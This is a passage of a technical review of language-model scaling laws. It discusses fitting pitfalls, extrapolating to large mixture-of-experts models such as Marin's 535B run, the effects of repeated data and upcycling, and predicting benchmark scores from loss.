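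This uncertainty can reverse a comparison between two designs. Lourie and colleagues compared two positions for a transformer's normalization layers, which keep values inside the network in a stable range. The design that performed worse in the experiments was predicted to eventually overtake the other if each had its own irreducible loss, but not if they shared one. The fine-grained and joint MoE laws use the same irreducible loss for dense and MoE models, so their forecasts of a growing MoE advantage depend partly on that assumption.

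### Carrying the settings to a larger model

Nobody can try 256 combinations of settings on a very large model. Developers instead tune small models and use a rule to adjust the settings as size and training length increase. The model card Marin Community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes the rule for the dense Delphi models. Part of it multiplies the learning rate by

(T₀/T)^0.3,

where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is a reference length of 2.5 billion. The factor is 0.74 for a run of 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the largest Delphi run, which used 600 billion. That is 240 times the reference length, so the learning rate of the large run was itself an extrapolation.

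Delphi's warmup always takes the first 10% of training, so a small model cannot spend nearly its whole run in warmup, as some of Kaplan and colleagues' models did. The learning rate falls during the last 20%. The optimizer holds each weight matrix at its initial overall size, so weight decay, which normally keeps weights from growing, does not need tuning.

A badly chosen learning rate would have raised the large run's loss above the level predicted from the small runs. The close match between Delphi's forecast and result is therefore evidence for both the tuning rule and the scaling law, although two errors in opposite directions could also have produced the match.

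### Why a fixed ratio hides information

Many teams train every small model on the same number of tokens per parameter, often about 20. This is sensible for a single model, but it makes the terms of a scaling law hard to separate. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, explain the problem with the Chinchilla formula:

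L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

If every run uses k tokens per parameter, then D = kN. If α and β are also equal, the formula becomes

L = E + (A + B/k^α)/N^α.

The data now determine only the sum in brackets, and many pairs of A and B give the same sum. Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and k is 20. With A = 500 and B = 1,000, a model of 1 billion parameters has a reducible loss of 0.60. With A = 150 and B = 2,000, the loss is also 0.60, and the two versions agree at every other model size if k stays at 20. At 200 tokens per parameter, however, they predict losses of 0.46 and 0.33 for the same 1-billion-parameter model, and runs at a ratio of 20 cannot show which is right.

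In practice the exponents differ slightly, so the data can partly separate A from B. But the fit becomes more fragile as the exponents get closer. The condition number, which measures how unevenly the data constrain the two constants, grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. The gap is 0.06 in the published Chinchilla law and 0.018 in the re-estimated version, so the condition number is about 11 times larger in the re-estimated version.

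Kricheli and colleagues tested two ways of choosing runs, using dense models of 5 million to 77 million parameters. One set of runs used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined 10 model sizes with 12 amounts of data, so the ratio varied much more. They fitted four kinds of scaling law on five collections of text and predicted the losses of held-out runs. The varied design had the lower error in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons. Its average error was 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the fixed ratios, even though the fixed-ratio laws had fitted their own training runs more closely.

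The 1,500 comparisons behind the 97.3% figure provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they come from 50 combinations of text, law and training stage, each fitted 30 times with different random starting points. Still, the varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. The losing design also used 12 ratios in a narrow range, whereas the algebra describes a single ratio. When the team drew equal-sized subsets from ten public collections of runs, the varied subsets won only 50% of the time, and 47% on the five collections with fully trained runs.

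A fit that forecast loss better did not necessarily give a plausible split of compute between model size and training data. In one pair of fits on Wikipedia text, the optimal model size grew with compute C as C^0.36 for the fixed ratios and C^0.68 for the varied design. The estimated irreducible loss in the varied-design fit was also zero.

The effect of a narrow design also depends on the formula. When Videau and colleagues fitted an L-shaped part of the Farseer grid instead of the full grid, the Chinchilla law's error on the most distant runs rose from 2.46% to 9.82%, while the error of their own Skaling law fell from 2.32% to 1.57%.

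For new experiments, Kricheli and colleagues recommend splitting the runs equally between two widely separated ratios. Ratios of 20 and 400 would pass their test. Hoffmann and colleagues' original runs also pass it easily, because their ratios ranged from 0.04 to 341.

The same algebra applies to an MoE model's total and active parameter counts. If their ratio is the same in every small run, fitting a law to those runs cannot separate their effects on the loss. The ratio was about 26 in the smallest model of Marin's scaling ladder, 23 in the largest, and 23 in the final 535B model. This near-constant ratio should not harm the forecast for the 535B model, which needs only the combined effect. But the ladder provides little information about how doubling the number of experts would change the loss.

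### Where a parabola puts the minimum

Researchers usually estimate the best model size for a fixed compute budget by fitting a parabola to loss against model size, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' second method. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can give the wrong answer even when the losses contain no noise.

If α and β are equal, a plot of loss against the logarithm of model size at a fixed budget rises equally steeply on both sides of its minimum. If they differ, one side is steeper, and the lowest point of a fitted parabola shifts towards the gentler side because a parabola is symmetric.

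Fitting parabolas shifts the estimated optimum by the same factor at every budget, so the exponent is correct but every recommended size is wrong by that factor. With the published Chinchilla exponents, the parabolas underestimated the best token count by 0.3% when the tested sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and by 5.1% when they ranged from one sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. When one exponent was three times the other, the errors for these two ranges were 1.7% and 23%.

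A second problem arises when the tested sizes are not centred on the optimum, which nobody knows in advance. The fitted exponent is still correct if the centre is off by the same factor at every budget, but if that factor changes as budgets grow, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases with extrapolation. The two problems together produced errors of up to 35% in the simulations.

Czech and colleagues applied the analysis to Llama 3, using points recovered from Meta's published chart. Their parabolas reproduced Meta's exponent of 0.537 for tokens. Extrapolated to the final budget, the parabolas gave about 60% more tokens than a direct fit of the Chinchilla formula. If the direct fit is right, the best model would have had roughly 640 billion parameters instead of 402 billion. The team estimated the waste at 6.5% of the compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million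 to $2.9 million. That 6.5% is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, as much as Marin's entire 535B run.

The shape of the loss curve explains little of this. The fitted Llama 3 exponents are almost equal, and in a simulation based on them, only 0.2% of the compute was wasted, even with a drifting centre. Most of the difference disappeared when Czech and colleagues removed off-centre points and budgets at which the loss hardly curved. The 60% figure also depends on the Chinchilla formula holding at 3,800 times the largest fitted budget, which nobody has checked by training the larger model.

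To fix this, the team fits the formula directly. For fixed α and β, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives the best values of those three exactly. The computer then has to search only over α and β instead of all five parameters. In simulations with noise, unequal exponents and drifting centres, the largest error in the exponent for model size was 34% with this method, 44% with Hoffmann and colleagues' version of the direct fit, and 716% with parabolas.

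The bias may be somewhat larger for MoE models, because the joint law's size and token exponents are further apart with eight experts than in a dense model. By a rough calculation, a parabola fitted to runs from one eighth to eight times the best size would misplace the optimum by less than 1% for the dense model and about 3% for the MoE model. Badly centred runs could cause much larger errors in both.

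The choice of fit also affects forecasts of loss. *Meta Models* (2026) compares several methods on the 81 small Delphi runs and seven larger ones. A plain Chinchilla fit missed the larger runs' losses by 0.149 on average, while the Delphi team's earlier forecast missed by 0.018. A third method, which used a general-purpose statistical model to correct the Chinchilla fit, missed by 0.009 on average, with an error of 0.005 at 10²¹ operations and 0.032 at 10²³. This method appeared after the large runs had finished, whereas Delphi's forecast for its largest run was made in advance.

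### Error ranges that are too narrow

A forecast should come with a range, but the standard way to calculate one assumes that the formula is correct. In *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi tested 95% intervals calculated this way on simulated losses resembling those of Pythia, a family of dense models. At scales larger than those used for the fit, all the losses fell within their intervals in only 61.3% of cases.

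If each interval had a true 95% chance of being right and the misses were independent, ten intervals would all be right only 60% of the time, so the 61% figure does not mean that each interval had a 61% chance of being right. But extrapolation errors tend to go in the same direction, which makes the intervals more likely to be all right or all wrong. Some of the shortfall therefore probably comes from individual intervals being right less than 95% of the time.

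The two researchers then used conformal prediction, which sets the width of an interval from a law's errors on runs left out of the fit. The new intervals had a target coverage of 90% and achieved 89.7%.

Many papers refit the law to random subsets of the runs and report how much the predictions vary. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) warns against using this spread as a prediction range for a new run, because it shrinks as the number of runs grows, even if the formula is wrong. The paper recommends measuring errors on runs that lie in the direction of the extrapolation. For example, a developer forecasting a run with ten times the compute of the largest small run could fit the law to the small runs that used less compute, then measure its error on those that used ten times more. This test would still not reveal a change that begins only beyond the largest small run.

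### How many runs, checkpoints and seeds

No fixed number of runs is enough for every fit. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen and colleagues (2024) advise developers to weigh the number of models against each model's size and number of training tokens. They based the guide on more than 1,000 laws fitted to 485 published models.

Using losses recorded during training, as well as final losses, greatly improved their fits. These checkpoints require almost no extra compute, but their losses can be misleading if the learning rate has not yet fallen. This needs particular care with MoE models because Clark and colleagues found that the measured benefit of experts changed with the stage of the learning-rate schedule.

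*Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) summarises two further findings from the guide. Models close in size to the target usually give the best estimates, but several small models can be more useful than one larger model because the loss also depends on the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data.

Porian and colleagues estimated that, for models with a loss of about 3, the standard deviation of the loss between seeds was about 0.002 on one collection of web text and 0.01 on another. It was larger for models with higher losses. In the earlier example with four runs, a random error of 0.01 in each run's loss would typically cause a forecast error of about 0.5%, more than twice Delphi's error. Training each small model with four seeds and averaging the results would halve that 0.5%.

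### The lack of tests on MoE models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from dense models. Porian and colleagues, Pearce and Song, Kricheli and colleagues, and the Delphi team trained only dense transformers, and Lourie and colleagues did not test MoE models. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found in *Gemstones* that changing a transformer's shape or training settings changes the recommendations derived from a scaling law, but they did not vary the number of experts.

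Czech and colleagues simulated one MoE case, using the published law of a multimodal model. The law's token exponent was 1.9 times its size exponent, and the parabola method wasted 10.1% of the compute, the most of the four laws they simulated. The difference may come from the mix of data types, since the multimodal model without experts also had unequal exponents and wasted 8.0%.

MoE models have more settings to tune than dense models, and the tuning rules for dense models may not work for them. Marin's router picks 8 of 384 experts for each token, so each expert receives on average one forty-eighth of the tokens in a batch. The 41,000-token batch that suited Porian and colleagues' smallest dense model would give each expert about 850 tokens per update. A larger batch might train the experts better but leave a short run with too few updates. A developer who copies the dense settings could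 undertrain the experts in the small runs, and the fitted law would then underestimate how much the experts contribute to a larger model.

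## Differences between the small models and the large one

A scaling law can fit small training runs closely and still predict a large run poorly if the large model differs from the small ones in a way the formula leaves out. The models may differ in architecture, routing, training length, training text or starting weights. Developers can detect some of these differences early by making the small runs more like the large one, but others appear only at full scale.

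### Using a dense law for an MoE model

A scaling law for dense models has one variable for model size, but an MoE model has two parameter counts, active and total. The table shows the corrected Chinchilla law's predictions for three Marin models using the active count, the total count, and the geometric mean of the two, which is a common rule of thumb.

| | Loss with active parameters | With the geometric mean | With total parameters | Spread |
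|---|---|---|---|---|
| 129B-A16B, 1 trillion tokens | 2.038 | 1.997 | 1.968 | 3.4% |
| Snowball (67B-A2B), 10 trillion tokens | 2.134 | 2.006 | 1.937 | 9.3% |
| 535B-A23B, 18 trillion tokens | 1.967 | 1.916 | 1.887 | 4.1% |

For the 535B model, the choice of parameter count changes the predicted loss by about 4%. Marin's two earlier MoE forecasts were within 1% of the actual loss, and its dense Delphi forecast was within 0.2%. The ambiguity is at least as large for many other current models. Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token* lists several that use about 3% of their parameters for each token, compared with 4.3% for Marin's model.

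Only the spread of predictions within each row is meaningful. The 129B model's measured loss was between about 2.23 and 2.25, roughly 10% above the highest prediction in its row. An MoE model with 16 billion active parameters should do at least as well as a dense model with 16 billion parameters, so most of the gap probably comes from Marin's different text and tokenizer, which no choice of parameter count can correct for.

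The geometric mean of active and total parameters, √(active × total), is meant to give the size of the dense model that would perform as well as the mixture-of-experts model. Results from earlier sections allow a rough check. The first model's total parameter count is an estimate, and the dense equivalents for the first two models come from fitted scaling laws.

| MoE model | Active | Total | Geometric mean | Dense equivalent |
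|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues' S-BASE, 64 experts | 1.3 billion | About 26 billion | 5.8 billion | 3.9 billion |
| Joint law, 8 experts, 44 billion tokens | 3.8 billion | 21 billion | 8.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| Ling-mini-beta | 0.85 billion | 17.5 billion | 3.9 billion | About 6.1 billion |

The rule's estimate is too high by about half for the first model and a quarter for the second, and too low by more than a third for Ling-mini-beta. The rule does not account for the router, the size of the experts or the number of training tokens, all of which differ between these models. If its estimate for the 535B model were wrong by a factor of 1.6, the predicted loss would change by about 0.6%. The rule therefore narrows the 4% spread considerably, but its likely error is still about three times Delphi's.

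*Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a variant that counts the attention blocks and shared parameters in full and multiplies the expert parameters by √(k/E), where k of E experts process each token. For Marin's model, this gives about 88 billion parameters and a predicted loss of 1.922, while the geometric mean gives 111 billion parameters. The paper justifies the rule by intuition and uses it to set training budgets, so the similar result is not independent evidence for either rule.

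A scaling law that uses the right parameter count can still have the wrong constants. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* predicts that routing shifts the constants by adding an overhead proportional to k log(eM/k), where M is the number of experts and k is the number each token is routed to. The fitted constants can account for this shift if every small run uses the same k and M as the large model, but not if the small runs are dense.

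Small runs can reveal this mismatch. *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (2026) compares a four-expert MoE model with two dense models, one matching its active parameter count (14.9 million) and the other its total (21.1 million). Whether the MoE model performs more like the smaller or the larger dense model would show which count describes it better. At this scale, though, the embedding table makes up almost two thirds of the smaller dense model, and the MoE model's total count is only 1.4 times its active count. For a model like Marin's, where the total is 23 times the active count, it is safer to fit a law directly to small MoE models with a similar ratio.

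### Uneven experts and dropped tokens

Li, Jin and colleagues describe MaxVio, a standard measure of how unevenly a router spreads tokens over its experts. It is the busiest expert's load minus the average load, divided by the average load. A MaxVio of 0.5 means the busiest expert receives 1.5 times the average load.

An uneven load causes more trouble when the experts are on different processors. Wojdyla considers a batch of 1,024 passages of 4,096 tokens, spread over 64 processors. Each of these 4.2 million tokens goes to 8 of 384 experts, so the average expert receives about 87,000 tokens in each layer. Marin's software reserved a fixed amount of space for the tokens it sent to the experts and dropped any that didn't fit. A dropped token skips the intended expert in that layer, but its other experts and the two shared ones still process it.

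Marin's 535B run dropped 3.4% of its token-to-expert assignments. If the drops were random, about 24% of tokens would miss at least one of their eight experts in a given layer, but almost none would miss all eight. According to Huxiu, the team trained on passages of about 4,000 tokens to balance the load and keep the drop rate near 3%. Shorter passages probably help because each batch mixes more documents, and tokens from the same document tend to favour the same experts.

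The direct effect on loss is probably small. The routed experts that process a token hold about 11 billion of the model's 23 billion active parameters, so losing 3.4% of them is roughly like having 1.6% fewer active parameters. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, this would raise the loss by less than 0.001. The effect could be larger if the dropped tokens are unusually hard to predict, or if dropping them interferes with the router's learning. He, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied overloaded experts in finished models, where the other experts have to wait for the busiest one. They also proposed discarding excess tokens, but at inference rather than during training, while the experts are still learning.

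Dropped tokens have little effect on a forecast's accuracy if the drop rate is similar in the small and large models, because the fitted constants already include their effect. The forecast becomes less accurate if the small models drop no tokens and the large one drops 3%. A developer can check for this by giving the small runs the same capacity limits. The load across experts may still become more uneven in a larger model or a longer run, so the small runs give only an estimate of the final drop rate.

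Adding experts also leaves each one with fewer training tokens. In the 535B run, the average expert processed 375 billion of the 18 trillion tokens. If the team had trained the model on 20 tokens per active parameter, the average expert would have processed under 10 billion. Small runs with the same number of experts and the same ratio of tokens to parameters reproduce this effect.

The number of tokens each expert receives per update is harder to reproduce in a small run. The large run used 46.1 million tokens per update, or about 960,000 per expert. A small run with a batch of 1 million tokens would give each expert about 21,000, which adds to the risk of undertraining its experts.

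### Instabilities that short runs hide

Scaling laws predict the loss of a run that trains normally. Dial describes several faults that the Marin team found while preparing the 535B run. Some are easier to detect in a small run than others.

The last layer's scores, called logits, kept growing until the loss diverged, but only when the team trained models far beyond the compute-optimal length. Although the optimizer held the last weight matrix at a fixed size, a separate multiplier on the values entering that matrix could still grow. The team's recipe prevents this with z-loss, a penalty on extreme outputs.

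This fault can appear in a small model if it trains for long enough. The smallest model in Marin's scaling ladder had 61 million active parameters. It would need about 48 billion tokens to match the large model's ratio of tokens to active parameters. Training on that many tokens would take less than a hundred-thousandth of the large run's compute. A run at 20 tokens per parameter would stop after 1.2 billion tokens, and the fault might never appear.

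Another fault appeared only when the team raised a learning rate above its planned value. The team had also applied the size-holding optimizer to the embedding table. In a small MoE model trained with 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, the largest spike in the table's gradient was about 6 times the median at the planned settings. Raising the table's learning rate by 20% increased this to about 60 times, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700 times. The team then changed the optimizer for the table. Testing small models slightly beyond the planned settings can therefore show how close a recipe is to failing.

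Some faults are so rare that short tests will probably miss them. On GPUs, an error in a calculation split across processors made the size of the last weight matrix collapse in about one run in ten, and in those runs at about one step in 10,000. A single 1,000-step test would have roughly a 1% chance of showing this. The 535B run took about 390,000 steps, so the fault could have occurred dozens of times if the run was affected. The team found the error by using the hardware as much as possible in the month before launch and looking through many charts by hand.

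Small runs cannot rule out every fault, as Marin found when its dense 32B model became unstable. The two MoE runs before the 535B model were better evidence of stability because they were closer to it in size and training length.

### Training far beyond the compute-optimal length

The Chinchilla formula suggests a simple way to forecast over-trained models, which read many more tokens than is compute-optimal. Suppose every run uses k tokens per parameter and the two exponents are equal. Since C ≈ 6ND, the model size is N = √(C/6k) and the token count is D = √(kC/6). The formula then becomes

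L = E + (A · k^(α/2) + B · k^(−α/2)) · (C/6)^(−α/2).

Changing k changes the bracketed term but not the exponent of compute, so the reducible losses of compute-optimal and over-trained models lie on parallel lines on logarithmic axes. A developer can use small models to measure the distance between the lines and assume it stays the same as compute grows.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues tested this idea on dense models in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024). They used experiments with 300 times less compute to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or about 640 tokens per parameter. They concluded that the loss of over-trained models scales predictably.

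A later refit to Gadre and colleagues' runs was less accurate. *Practical Scaling Laws* fitted the Chinchilla formula to about 90% of the runs in several public collections and predicted the rest, which used the most compute. The typical error was 3.7% on Gadre and colleagues' runs, 2.3% on the original Chinchilla runs, 2.2% on the Farseer runs and 9.8% on those of Porian and colleagues. Over-training may have added to the 3.7% error, but the errors vary more among the other collections, so this comparison cannot isolate its effect.

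The parallel lines also depend on the Chinchilla formula being right. Farseer and the Skaling law let the benefit of extra tokens depend on model size. If they are correct, the distance between the lines changes with scale, and the distance measured on small models is wrong for a large one.

Snowball provides the best evidence from a heavily over-trained MoE run. It had 5,000 tokens per active parameter and finished within 1% of its target. Feuer calls it the project's first over-trained MoE model and lists stability over 10 trillion tokens among the team's competing aims. But a good forecast for an over-trained model does not prove that a law fitted near the compute-optimal ratio would have worked, because a team can also over-train its small runs. Marin seems to have over-trained the small runs in its ladder for the 535B model, the largest of which had roughly 1,000 tokens per active parameter.

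Ling-mini-beta, which trained on about 1,200 tokens per active parameter, is a less direct test. Its advantage over a dense model roughly matched the prediction, but both models trained on the same text for the same length of time, so an error in the estimated effect of over-training could have cancelled out in the comparison.

Over-training also makes errors in the size term matter more. If the corrected Chinchilla law counts only active parameters, a model with 23 billion of them trained on 20 tokens per parameter has almost equal size and token terms, 0.120 and 0.113. With 18 trillion tokens, the token term falls to 0.030, so the size term makes up 80% of the reducible loss. A forecast for an over-trained MoE model therefore depends heavily on how its parameters are counted, which is the most ambiguous part of applying a dense law to it.

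As with Delphi, the developer also has to extrapolate the learning rate. Dial's rule for Marin's MoE models makes the learning rate proportional to the number of tokens to the power −0.346 if the model's width and batch size stay the same. A run with 18 times as many tokens would therefore need about 37% of the learning rate. A ladder of compute-optimal runs doesn't test this rule or the predicted loss, but small over-trained runs can test both with little compute.

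### Repeated text

In an essay on scaling, Beren argues that clear scaling laws exist only for the loss on a fixed distribution of text. Even when the distribution is fixed, the Chinchilla formula can fail if the model reads some of the text more than once. The formula's token count, D, does not distinguish new tokens from repeated ones, so reading 1 billion tokens ten times counts the same as reading 10 billion different tokens.

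*Practical Scaling Laws* proposes a formula that separates the two:

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c · N^γ/D^δ.

T is the total number of tokens read, and D is the number of unique tokens. The first term of h accounts for a model that is too small, the second for too little training, and the third for overfitting, in which a model learns its training text so closely that it predicts new text less well. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. It equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 10.4 for 32,000 tokens. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the predicted loss between E and L₀.

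When h is small and no text repeats, the formula behaves much like the Chinchilla law. With a limited amount of text, however, it gives a best model size even if compute is unlimited. As T grows, b/T^β disappears, and the sum of the other two terms is lowest at

N* = (αa · D^δ/(γc))^(1/(α + γ)).

A model larger than N* overfits so much that its loss is higher than that of a model of size N*. The Chinchilla formula cannot produce this result, because its predicted loss always falls as N grows.

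The paper tested the new formula on nine collections of runs, five of them from published studies of language models. For each collection, it held out roughly the 10% of runs with the most compute in one test and the runs with the most unique data in another. The new formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of the 18 tests, and in those 16 the best competing formula's error was typically 1.5 times as large.

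The Chinchilla formula did poorly on the one published collection of runs with repeated text, where its error on the runs that used the most compute was 9.3%. An earlier correction for repeated text, designed by the researchers who produced the collection, lowered the error only to 8.3%. The new formula did better than both, but it has eight constants to fit instead of five. It also predicts the lowest loss reached at any point in training, which for an overfitting model may be well below the final loss.

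These language-model tests used dense models, but repeating data harms MoE models sooner. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained dense and MoE models with 80 million, 200 million and 1 billion active parameters. Each model was trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter in total, but the team varied how many of those tokens were unique.

| Times the model reads each token | Dense models | MoE models |
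|---|---|---|
| 4 | Little change | Noticeably higher loss than with new text |
| 8 | Slightly higher loss | Clearly higher loss, but still below the dense models |
| 32 | Now better than MoE | Now worse than dense |

The harm from repetition depended mainly on total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters responded to repetition about as strongly as MoE models with 80 million active parameters and 158 million to 244 million in total. The pattern was similar with four times as many training tokens. The N in the overfitting term should therefore probably be an MoE model's total parameter count, even if the active count works better elsewhere in the formula.

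Jha and colleagues suggest that the router is part of the cause. After only 10% of training, about 60% of tokens in their 80-million-parameter MoE models kept the same top expert from one checkpoint to the next, and by the end more than 95% did. Each expert therefore keeps training on the same small part of the text. The experts also became harder to replace. Training on the text 32 times instead of once made removing an expert 2.3 times as harmful in a model with 128 experts, but only 1.1 times as harmful in one with 16.

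The router does not fully explain the overfitting, since dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced it without making the routing less fixed. With strong dropout, MoE models did better than dense ones even when trained on the same text 64 times. But dropout raised the loss when there was little repetition, so adding it only to the large run would create another difference between it and the small runs. In separate work on diffusion language models, Ni also found that, among models that predict one token after another, an MoE model did worst on repeated data.

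Large runs repeat text. Held reports that Marin started with 25.25 trillion tokens and removed 2.13 trillion as duplicates, leaving 23.12 trillion, more than the 18 trillion used to train its model. But the team draws on some groups of documents more than others, and Held notes that some documents are worth repeating many times.

Ordinary small runs can completely miss the harm from repeating data. Suppose a collection of 100 billion tokens supplies 5% of the training text. A run on 18 trillion tokens draws 900 billion from the collection, so it uses the collection nine times. A small run on 48 billion tokens draws only 2.4 billion and repeats nothing. To match the nine repetitions in the small run, the developer has to shrink the collection to about 270 million tokens. Even then, the small model would probably show less harm because it has fewer total parameters, so the developer needs to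 repeat the test at several model sizes.

The effect on the overall forecast depends on how much of the text repeats. When Jha and colleagues mixed repeated code with new web text, the loss on code rose as before, but the loss on web text rose only if code made up at least half of the training tokens. A forecast of average loss might therefore look accurate while the model does worse than expected on the repeated text.

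### Starting from a trained dense model

Most scaling laws assume that training starts from random weights. Upcycling instead starts from a trained dense model, which the developer converts into an MoE model. Each expert starts as a copy of the dense model's feed-forward network, and only the router starts from random weights. Because the experts are identical at first, the MoE model starts with the dense model's loss.

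Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found that a longer-trained dense model gives a lower starting loss but slower progress afterwards. They suggest that the copied weights are already so close to their best values that the experts struggle to become different from one another. Their law is

L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + B/N₁^β + E.

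D₁ is the number of tokens used to train the dense model, D₂ the number used after upcycling, and N₁ the size of the dense model. The constant α₃ is positive, so a larger D₁ makes the loss fall more slowly as D₂ grows. In tests on models with eight experts, removing this interaction between D₁ and D₂ raised the typical error from 0.011 to 0.018 when each token used one expert, and from 0.003 to 0.010 when it used two.

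The table shows the team's fitted laws applied to an 8-expert model based on a dense 1-billion-parameter model already trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Tokens after upcycling | Loss of the upcycled model | Loss from scratch with the same number of tokens | Tokens needed from scratch to match the upcycled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 2.236 | 2.294 | 16 billion |
| 100 billion | 2.065 | 2.051 | 85 billion |

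Upcycled models have a lower loss than models trained from scratch early in training, but a higher loss later. The scaling law for models trained from scratch would therefore predict a loss 2.6% too high for an upcycled model after 10 billion tokens and 0.7% too low after 100 billion. Because the error changes sign, it is hard to correct with a fixed adjustment.

The law helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about upcycling. One found that training from scratch needed more tokens than the dense model's original training to catch up, while another found that it needed fewer. According to Liew and colleagues, the number needed depends on the dense model's size and how long it was trained. When the dense and upcycled stages use the same number of tokens, training from scratch becomes more efficient beyond about 4 billion tokens for a model like the one in the table, and sooner for larger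 models. If no trained dense model exists yet, training from scratch is the better choice under their law.

A developer can detect this effect by upcycling small dense models and varying the length of both training stages, since varying only the second would miss the interaction. The team's combined law predicted its validation runs with a typical error of 0.015, but it covers only models with eight experts, two of them active, and dense models of up to 1 billion parameters. For a much larger dense model already trained on trillions of tokens, the developer would have to extrapolate the interaction as well as the loss.

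## From predicted loss to predicted abilities

Developers cannot tell from a loss forecast alone, even a perfect one, whether a planned model will answer exam questions correctly or write working code. They also have to predict test scores from loss, which introduces further error. This step is harder for MoE models because a dense model and an MoE model with the same loss can be good at different tasks.

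### Why scores lag behind probabilities

The Delphi team forecast loss and scores on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), HumanEval (programming problems where the model's code must pass tests) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems with numerical answers). According to Marin's model card, scores stay near chance for models trained with less than about 10²¹ operations, even though the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

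This follows from the scoring rules, which take the option a model gives the highest probability as its answer to a multiple-choice question. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 10% and a wrong one 50%. A larger model gives them 25% and 40%, and a still larger one 36% and 34%. The probability of the correct option rises at every step, but only the largest model gets the question right. Accuracy hardly moves until correct options begin to overtake wrong ones on many questions.

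Written answers have a different obstacle, which is that one mistake can ruin a whole solution. Suppose a solution has 100 tokens, the model has to get all of them right, and its chance of success is the same for each:

| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Chance of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.051 | 0.6% |
| 97% | 0.030 | 5% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 37% |

The example exaggerates the effect, since most problems have many correct solutions. But it shows how a steady fall in loss can produce a score that stays near zero and then climbs quickly.

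### Delphi's two-step forecast

The Delphi team therefore fitted its scaling law to measures that improve smoothly. It used the log-probability of each option for multiple-choice tests and bits per byte for HumanEval and GSM8K. Both measure how well the model predicts the benchmark's answers, so they are closer to the final score than the loss on general text is.

A second curve then converts the predicted measure into a score. It is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The small Delphi models all sit on the flat lower part, so the team couldn't use them to find where the curve starts to rise and instead fitted it to a pool of models from outside the Delphi family.

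The steep part of the curve magnifies errors. For illustration, suppose accuracy on a four-option test depends on the loss x as

accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + e^(20(x − x₀))),

where x₀ is the loss at the middle of the curve. If the predicted loss is 0.02 too high at that point, the predicted accuracy is about 7 percentage points too low. The same error near the bottom of the curve, at a loss 0.2 higher, changes the prediction by less than 1 point. Forecasts are least reliable where a model is just acquiring an ability.

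The model card gives no errors for the three benchmark forecasts, and the accuracy of Delphi's loss forecast says little about theirs.

The outside models that Marin's test suite compares with Delphi (Qwen 3, Llama 2 and 3, OLMo 2 and Marin 8B) are mostly dense. A curve fitted to dense models gives the right score for an MoE model only if dense and MoE models that predict the answers equally well also score equally well.

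### Equal loss, different strengths

Loss is an average over many kinds of text, and models improve faster on some kinds than on others. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) measures these differences with 255 models trained on 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. If the losses on two kinds of text each follow a power law in compute C, their ratio is

L₁/L₂ = (a₁/a₂) · C^(α₂ − α₁).

The fraction a₁/a₂ sets the initial gap, and the exponent determines whether more compute narrows or widens it. The gaps between academic subjects in MMLU narrowed with scale, but those between regional varieties of English did not all change in the same direction. A forecast of average loss can be correct even if the model does better than expected on one kind of text and worse on another.

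Adding experts also helps some tasks more than others. Experts give a model more parameters in which to store facts but add little computation per token. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) proved that no number of experts of a given width can solve certain problems about graphs (networks of points and links) that a slightly wider dense model can solve. When they trained MoE models with a fixed number of active parameters, adding experts kept improving performance on tasks that depend on memorised facts, but the gains on reasoning levelled off.

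Abnar and colleagues, whose scaling law includes a sparsity term, also compared dense and sparse models with the same loss. Sparsity made little difference on most kinds of task, including tests of world knowledge. But denser models did better on reading comprehension, where the model answers questions about a passage. The team suggested that this may be because denser models do more computation on each token.

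In a larger comparison, Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart had nearly equal losses and similar average benchmark scores. But two models can have similar averages even when one is better at knowledge tasks and worse at reasoning tasks.

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues trained families of MoE models on 125 billion tokens each, varying the width, the number of experts and the number of experts active per token. As total parameters increased, loss fell and scores on knowledge questions kept rising. Scores on mathematics benchmarks such as GSM8K stopped rising and sometimes fell, even as loss continued to improve.

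They identified two causes. Among models with the same training loss, those that did more computation per token reasoned better. Reasoning also depended on the ratio of training tokens to total parameters, and was best at around 20 tokens per parameter. Adding experts lowers this ratio if the amount of training text stays fixed. A developer who chooses the number of experts by predicted loss alone could therefore end up with a model too sparse for mathematics.

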